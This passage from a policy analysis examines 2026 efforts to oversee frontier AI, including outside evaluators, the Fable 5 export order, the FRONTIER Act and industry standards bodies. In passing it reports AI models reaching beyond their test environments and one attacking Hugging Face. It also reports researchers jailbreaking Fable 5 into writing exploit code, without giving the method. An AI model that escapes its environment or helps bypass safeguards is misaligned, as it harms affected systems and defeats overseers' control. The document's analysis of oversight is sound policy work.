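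This design has two good features. It covers models that a company uses internally, so it could include a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. It also has several developers take part in the same review, so one that refuses would be expected to explain why, while a company that deals with an evaluator on its own can end the relationship more quietly.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

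All of these arrangements began as agreements between an evaluator and a company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, made outside assessment a shared promise. President Trump, who calls AI "super intelligence", signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

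Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
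3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large companies use a similar structure to keep their accounts accurate. One benefit is that a manager who wants to ignore a bad test result has to get past an internal team, an outsider and a committee of directors. The first layer also applies during training, so the controls should operate well before a deployment decision. The signatories had reason to care about this, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

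The outside auditor's role in the accord is modest, though. It assesses whether the company's controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to release. It sends its reports to the directors, who have a duty to the company and its shareholders, and it cannot overrule them if they disagree.

No one can enforce the accord either. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would break a public promise to the president. That could hurt a business that needs the government's goodwill, but the harm would depend on whether the president minded. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they may write many of the rules their auditors apply.

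The accord's breadth may be its most useful feature. It covers the four developers in METR's pilot and adds xAI and NVIDIA. It also leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Legislators would then have an existing practice to build on, and the companies would find it harder to call outside assessment unworkable.

### Whether METR is a real check

SE Gyges, in September 2026, and Evelyn Aswad, writing in *Just Security* that October, argued that METR is no real check on the developers it evaluates. Considerable evidence supports this view. METR has no power over a release. Anthropic chose what to redact and dropped a check that METR had planned. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, a problem separate from any doubts about evaluators' funding or social ties. In 2025, after an early review for Anthropic,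 METR wrote that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Weak oversight can also be worse than none if people mistake it for strong oversight. A customer or a senator who hears that independent evaluators work in Anthropic's offices may assume that the evaluators would step in if something went wrong. METR has tried to prevent this misunderstanding, saying some years ago that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. But a company that advertises its evaluators has less reason than METR to emphasize what they cannot do.

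EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability is a particular weakness of embedded work compared with benchmark tests on public models, which other laboratories can repeat. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an analysis that rests on internal data and redacted findings.

Still, outside evaluators can have some influence through access and publication, even without a veto. Before November, Anthropic's public position was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR then published its estimate, and the same day Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding to a general audience. The article omitted that METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, but the public still learned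 something important that the company had described less plainly.

Embedded evaluators may also affect how companies write public risk reports, though outsiders cannot observe this. An employee drafting a report now knows that METR may compare it with the private version, and may choose franker wording from the start. Published findings are also useful to people with more power, such as legislators, who can write rules, and investors, who can ask why a company's account differs from its evaluator's. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the Hugging Face incident to the US Senate in September.

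A veto would have added little in the case of the August report. METR thought the risk from the July models was low, so it had no reason to block them. The problem was how Anthropic described its progress, and publication is a good way to correct a misleading description.

Public reporting is a poor remedy for a dangerous model that is about to be released. METR's reviews of the February and August reports came out in May and November, each about three months later, which is longer than the usual gap between model releases. The embedded team may notice a danger much earlier, but if it cannot persuade Anthropic before the release, the public will read about the danger when the model is already in use.

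## Giving a government the power to block a model

A government can stop a release even when the developer objects, which no private evaluator can do. A law could create a licensing system, in which nobody may release a frontier model without official approval and the developer has to justify the release. It could instead let developers release models when they choose but give the government a suspension power, which it would have to justify using. A law can also require a government test before release but make the result only advisory.

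In 2026, no federal AI law gave the US government any of these powers. In June it intervened with two developers anyway, using an export control order in one case and a request in the other.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Before the launch, US officials, UK AISI and several private organizations helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

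The Commerce Department's ban on foreign users came three days after the launch and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

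*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, believed that the trick could produce a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic answered that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order blocked only what attackers could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and the government did not describe its evidence publicly, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

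Jeffrey Kessler answered questions about the order in Congress in July. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. According to S&P Global (2026), he said other agencies had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to. He also said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, which is in another part of the department.

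It isn't clear how much influence CAISI had. Sexton writes that Amazon's warning reached officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests for programming help. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. Sexton objects that the administration never explained what had made the model safe.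 Other developers learned that a jailbreak could take a product off the market without learning how severe the jailbreak had to be.

Anthropic has since started drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A government might want its own scale, since the companies have an interest in one that keeps their products on sale. But any published scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June.

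Because the government didn't state its grounds, people also suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, the same way. The government may have had a purely technical reason, but disclosing it would have been the easiest way to show that.

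### Whether export law covered the model

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, and has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that the June order was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

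The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, as Just Security noted at the time, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet it covered foreign nationals from all countries and did not explain what military use Fable had enabled.

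The essay also argues that using a chatbot probably doesn't count as an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That exclusion weakens a reply the government could make, that a foreign company can collect enough answers to train its own model.

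Rozenshtein finds the government's legal position more plausible. Some of the model's answers might contain controlled information, such as how to make a tool for cyberattacks. That would justify controls on those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters did not work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law covered it. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

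Even if the order was lawful, export law is poorly suited to this purpose. It separates users by nationality, but an American criminal can misuse a dangerous model as easily as a foreign one. The order also barred some researchers Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem.

### The review of GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models qualified. A developer could then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.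 The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence.

The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI tests models that developers choose to submit, and it has no authority of its own to demand a model or delay a release.

The 60 days ran until 1 August, but the government was already reviewing GPT-5.6 in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the Fable order, and that the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. The administration then asked for a limited release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to approve the first customers case by case, and that nobody outside knew what criteria it would use. OpenAI agreed,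 but Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

OpenAI's own rules did not call for these limits. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol had stayed below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Its reason was that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not complete one. The government may have been more cautious because it knew something classified about likely attackers. It may also have been nervous after the Fable dispute. It published no assessment that would help decide between these explanations.

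OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

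That was formally true, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its newest products overnight. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that hears this will find it hard to refuse even a voluntary request. The government gets much of the effect of a veto without making a formal decision that the company could appeal or the public could examine.

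The informal approach had some advantages. Officials acted within days, and the restrictions on both companies ended within three weeks. Anthropic also agreed to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. If a jailbreak really had made a serious attack possible, a slower procedure could have led to far more harm than 18 days without Fable. But the same speed and secrecy would help an administration that wanted to punish a company for something else. A good law would let the government act quickly but require it to justify its decision soon afterwards.

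### What the European Union can already do

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office exercises those powers. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

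Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can challenge the Commission in the EU courts. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026.

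A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it commit to judging whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead, and to sending the AI Office a report on the model around the time they release it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. The EU can therefore suspend a model but does not license models, and a developer can release one before officials have finished reading the report.

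The Act provides a stronger legal basis than the US government had in June because it names the possible measures, the reasons for them and the court that reviews them. But withdrawing a model from the European market would leave it available elsewhere, and the power to restrict sales does little about a model that an American developer uses only internally.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed American proposal in July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

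The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only by staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first.

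If the verifier found problems, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on the response. The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the verifier's corrections, but Commerce could write rules that require it in some cases. Without such rules, most of the findings would be advisory.

The blocking power applies to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A verifier that finds such a risk to be imminent must tell the Commerce Secretary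 within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can also act without a verifier's referral.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the order can come first.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
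3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, giving written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison. The orders would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by making a small update.

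The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be close. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon next year might qualify today. A definition this broad would be sensible for a danger that nobody can undo once the model's weights are public, but it would also leave the Secretary considerable discretion. The court could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

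Sexton instead criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. A developer could release a model between two of the verifier's reports, and the government would act only if somebody noticed a problem.

### What developers and advocacy groups propose

OpenAI would give the government a smaller role. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once it has enough expertise, to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they responded. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules for AI. Its plan lets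 governments set the rules for testing and disclosure, but the developer would still make the hardest decision, whether to release a model that the testers consider too dangerous.

Anthropic asked for more in June, a few days before the government acted against it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to aeroplanes, which must be tested before they may carry passengers. Under his proposal, a government agency or an authorized private tester would assess each model for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment found unacceptable risks. Amodei wants the law to protect against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

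A later draft appears to be much weaker. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The standard in June had been "unacceptable" risk. Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, because a vague government power had been used against it. That reason makes it harder to explain the higher standard, because a court could apply the June standard too.

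Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also proposes a role for courts, but would let the government act first. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which ARI published in August, would let senior officials halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal in the normal way. The order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

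ARI expects the government to use this power rarely, because developers would have to write conditions for stopping into their own frameworks. The government would set minimum standards for those frameworks and check whether companies met them. If officials and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they settled the question. This part of the plan could matter more than the emergency power, because it would let the government hold up a model over a technical dispute without showing that anything terrible was about to happen.

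Sexton's plan for mandatory approval goes furthest. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could decide whether to approve a model. Sexton thinks private verifiers might protect the decision from White House interference, but they would have more trouble getting classified information, and the companies they review would pay them.

California has chosen to gather evidence first. Senate Bill 53 lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but not veto a release. *Trust but Verify*, a report Ziosi (2026) co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach because early rules could lock in poor methods, while a long delay could leave people unprotected. It says the state still needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would bar states, including California, from imposing new duties on developers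 in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

| Law or proposal | Who reviews | Who may block | What they must show | Hearing and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints | European Commission | For risk-reducing measures, serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal courts |
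| Anthropic, June (Amodei) | Government agency or authorized private testers | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Protection against favouritism, with no court named |
| Anthropic, leaked October draft | Evaluators without a licence | The government, through a court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court decides first |
| OpenAI | CAISI | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
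| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | Court within days, then normal appeal |
| Third Way (Sexton) | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | CAISI or the verifiers | That the model failed a safety evaluation | Time-limited decisions, with no court named |

### How these rules would have handled Fable 5

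In the Fable case, the alarming evidence arrived after the release. Outside testers had examined the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, so Fable might well have passed the review that Sexton proposes. Officials would then have faced the same report from Amazon three days after the release. A licensing system therefore also needs a power to recall models, with its own procedure and standard of proof.

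OpenAI's plan would not give the government the power to block a model. Under it, CAISI could have published its view of the jailbreak, and Anthropic would have decided what to do. If Anthropic was right about the facts, its customers would have avoided 18 days without the models. But if Sacks was right, the public would have depended on a company that, by his account, had already refused to act.

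Under ARI's plan, the government could still have suspended Fable on the evening of 12 June. By the evening of 15 June, it would have had to go to court or let the order lapse. A judge would have had to consider Anthropic's argument that weaker models could write the same exploit. It seems a court could settle that question quickly with help from technical experts. Anthropic's October draft would have brought in the judge before the suspension. That protects a company better against a mistaken order, but it leaves a dangerous model running while lawyers prepare the case.

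The FRONTIER Act would have required the Commerce Secretary to describe the danger, notify Congress within three days and share the evidence at a hearing. Anthropic could have argued that a few minor software flaws fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But except for constitutional claims, no court could have reviewed the order until it became final. That might have taken 45 days, longer than the whole dispute, which lasted 18 days. For a company whose newest model may be out of date within months, a right to go to court after six weeks is much less useful than a right to go after three days.

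The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who ignored the procedure could not enforce the restriction. This provision responds directly to orders like the one in June, but whether it applies depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick spoke of diversion risks, and the letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds, deny that the order had anything to do with catastrophic risk, and leave the company to prove otherwise.

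It also matters which official decides. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, the same official who wrote to Anthropic in June. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but could issue an order even if the Under Secretary thought the evidence was poor. Congress could require both to agree, at least for orders lasting more than a few days. A president could still appoint two people who would do as they were told, but at least one would have to put a technical judgement in writing.

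## Giving the power to an industry body

A self-regulatory organization is a body, run or funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members and can punish those who break them. For frontier AI, such a body could have technical staff paid by the companies, rather than politicians, make the first decision about a model. Its power over an unwilling company would depend mainly on what that company would lose by leaving.

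### How FINRA makes brokers obey

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong. A brokerage that resigned would have to close most of its business, so it cannot win a softer rule by threatening to leave.

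FINRA writes the rules, and the SEC has to approve most of them. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and normally decides within 45 days, although it can take up to 240. If it misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. Firms and their employees must hand over records and testify when asked, and FINRA can expel those who refuse. METR has no such powers over Anthropic, which could cancel a METR check halfway through.

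If FINRA's enforcement staff believe a firm has broken a rule, they can settle with it or bring a complaint before a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar individuals from the business. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay $70 million, of which $57 million was a fine and the rest went to customers. It fined Robinhood another $26 million in March 2025, less than 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. FINRA rarely expels firms. It expelled 16 in 2018 and 2 in 2020, out of roughly 3,500 members.

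Some critics think FINRA is too gentle. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. Kahn also cites a consulting firm's study of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". The firm counted at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label, but FINRA gave it to none of them in the first year. The firm advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it may lean towards finding fault, but its judgement doesn't affect the fact that FINRA labelled none of the 13.

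An AI body would find it even harder to use its strongest penalty, expulsion. FINRA can lose any one member and keep operating. If three developers funded an AI body equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its income.

### How the nuclear industry relies on peer pressure

US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives of the other companies do, and a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can also be expensive.

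Peer pressure has a good chance of working in this industry because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Most of the companies also had little reason to compete when they set up the institute, since each served its own region. AI developers are also exposed to some extent to one another's failures, as the Hugging Face breach showed when it brought scrutiny to all of them. But they compete with one another, so a developer that heard a rival's model had failed a review might see a chance to release its own model first.

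Even for nuclear plants, peer pressure has needed government enforcement to work. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and top executives soon left.

### What Hassabis proposed

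In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body modeled on FINRA. He had spent months briefing officials and the heads of other AI companies, and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

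The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier-class. Developers would share these models with it for up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. It would design the first tests with the developers, and later write some of its own and keep those secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

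Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would give the body a veto and put the burden of proof on the developer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this gradual approach with Amodei's plan, under which a federal agency could block models from the first day. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough.

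The proposal leaves some large gaps. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model the day before release and still count as having taken part. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and the companies paying for the body could keep finding reasons to wait. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. The compulsory test would apply to deployment in the US market, so it might not cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

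### From the proposal to a body without the government

Many people in the industry liked the idea, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The administration considered a version with an independent regulator, overseen by the SEC and advised by industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

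That version stalled. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an executive order, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

CNN reported on 14 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body, and that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). OpenAI confirmed the work a day later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *报道：Anthropic、OpenAI和谷歌讨论合作成立AI行业标准机构* reports that Altman had told his staff that the companies would have to create the body themselves, without the US government's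 backing.

By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would draw up common rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors, but that nobody had specified how it would enforce them. 李 adds that the working group had not decided who could join or whether the body would test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing needed.

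| Source of force | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's July proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Voluntary, but the insurer requires it | Voluntary review at first, later compulsory for US deployment | Undecided |
| Control over the rules | SEC approves most of them | Industry | Federal oversight, without details | No government oversight |
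| Access | Firms must hand over records | Companies accept inspections | Developers share models before release | Undecided |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Embarrassment and higher premiums | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not specified |
| Appeal | SEC, then federal court | Not applicable | Not specified | Not specified |

The September plan therefore has none of FINRA's sources of power yet. It is closer to INPO, but without the insurer or the federal regulator. Hassabis's version would gain real power once review became compulsory, which would almost certainly take an act of Congress, because FINRA's authority comes from securities laws. Until then, a company that disliked a finding could release its model and leave the body. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy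 group, similarly argued that outside testers cannot change how companies behave unless other rules require companies to fix what the testers find.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Developers that agreed to hold back their next models would be cutting the supply of a product, and customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses.

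Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI developers who claimed that a race between them was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

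The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test for biological dangers carries the least risk, because it is an ordinary technical standard and each developer can still decide what to do with its own result. A rule against releasing models that fail the test is riskier, though a court might accept it if the test were fair and the danger real. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal is the riskiest, since it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

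Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. A 2004 law already reduces the damages that a standards body can face if it notifies the government of its work, but the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs could still do so. Courts have been more lenient where a federal agency closely supervises the conduct, and this has protected parts of the securities industry. The September plan gave up government oversight and so lost this protection.

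### Limits on private bodies with public power

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let a private body exercise government power, but courts generally allow it if a public agency keeps control of the decisions.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, tested this limit. A FINRA panel ordered its expulsion in 2022 for charging customers unreasonable fees. FINRA later accused it of continuing to break the rules and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body could put a firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case. They let FINRA's own hearing go ahead, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. The ruling was preliminary and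 applied only to expulsion, so it left most of FINRA's powers in place.

A ban on one model is milder than expulsion, because the developer can still sell its other models. But a developer could argue that a long ban would destroy most of the model's value before any official had reviewed the decision. Congress could let a federal agency review each ban within a few days, but the agency would then need its own experts, and a president who wanted to favour one company could put pressure on it. An industry body can take over the testing and the first decision, but if its decisions have the force of law, the government will probably have to keep the final decision.

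### Whether the leading companies would write rules for their rivals

The most common objection to an industry body is that the companies that founded it could use safety rules to keep out competitors. 李 reports fears that the new authority would block rivals, particularly developers who let anyone download their models, because those developers might have little part in writing the standards.

Companies have abused standards bodies in this way before. In 1980 a US fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that antitrust law could apply to what they had done. An AI equivalent would probably look more respectable. For example, the body could require every frontier developer to monitor how customers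 use its model. There is a good safety case for such a rule, but a developer that publishes its model's weights could never comply, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face less low-priced competition.

Hassabis's design would avoid part of the problem. It exempts models below the frontier threshold, so most start-ups would face no rules and the founding companies would bear most of the cost. It also reserves board seats for independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. But it does not guarantee them a majority, whereas FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors.

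Supporters of an industry body reply that the companies have the expertise and can act faster than a legislature. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic made a version of this case in Europe, arguing for industry practices that evolve quickly alongside government oversight. Recent events in Washington support their argument. Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. A government that turns away people with experience at a leading developer will have trouble finding anyone who can test these models.

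The argument about speed is weaker for a body with FINRA's powers. If a federal agency had up to 240 days to approve each new rule, four generations of models could appear in that time, at the current pace of about one every two months. To avoid this delay, Congress would have to let the body update its technical tests without approval and require approval only for rules about who must submit models and what happens if a model fails.

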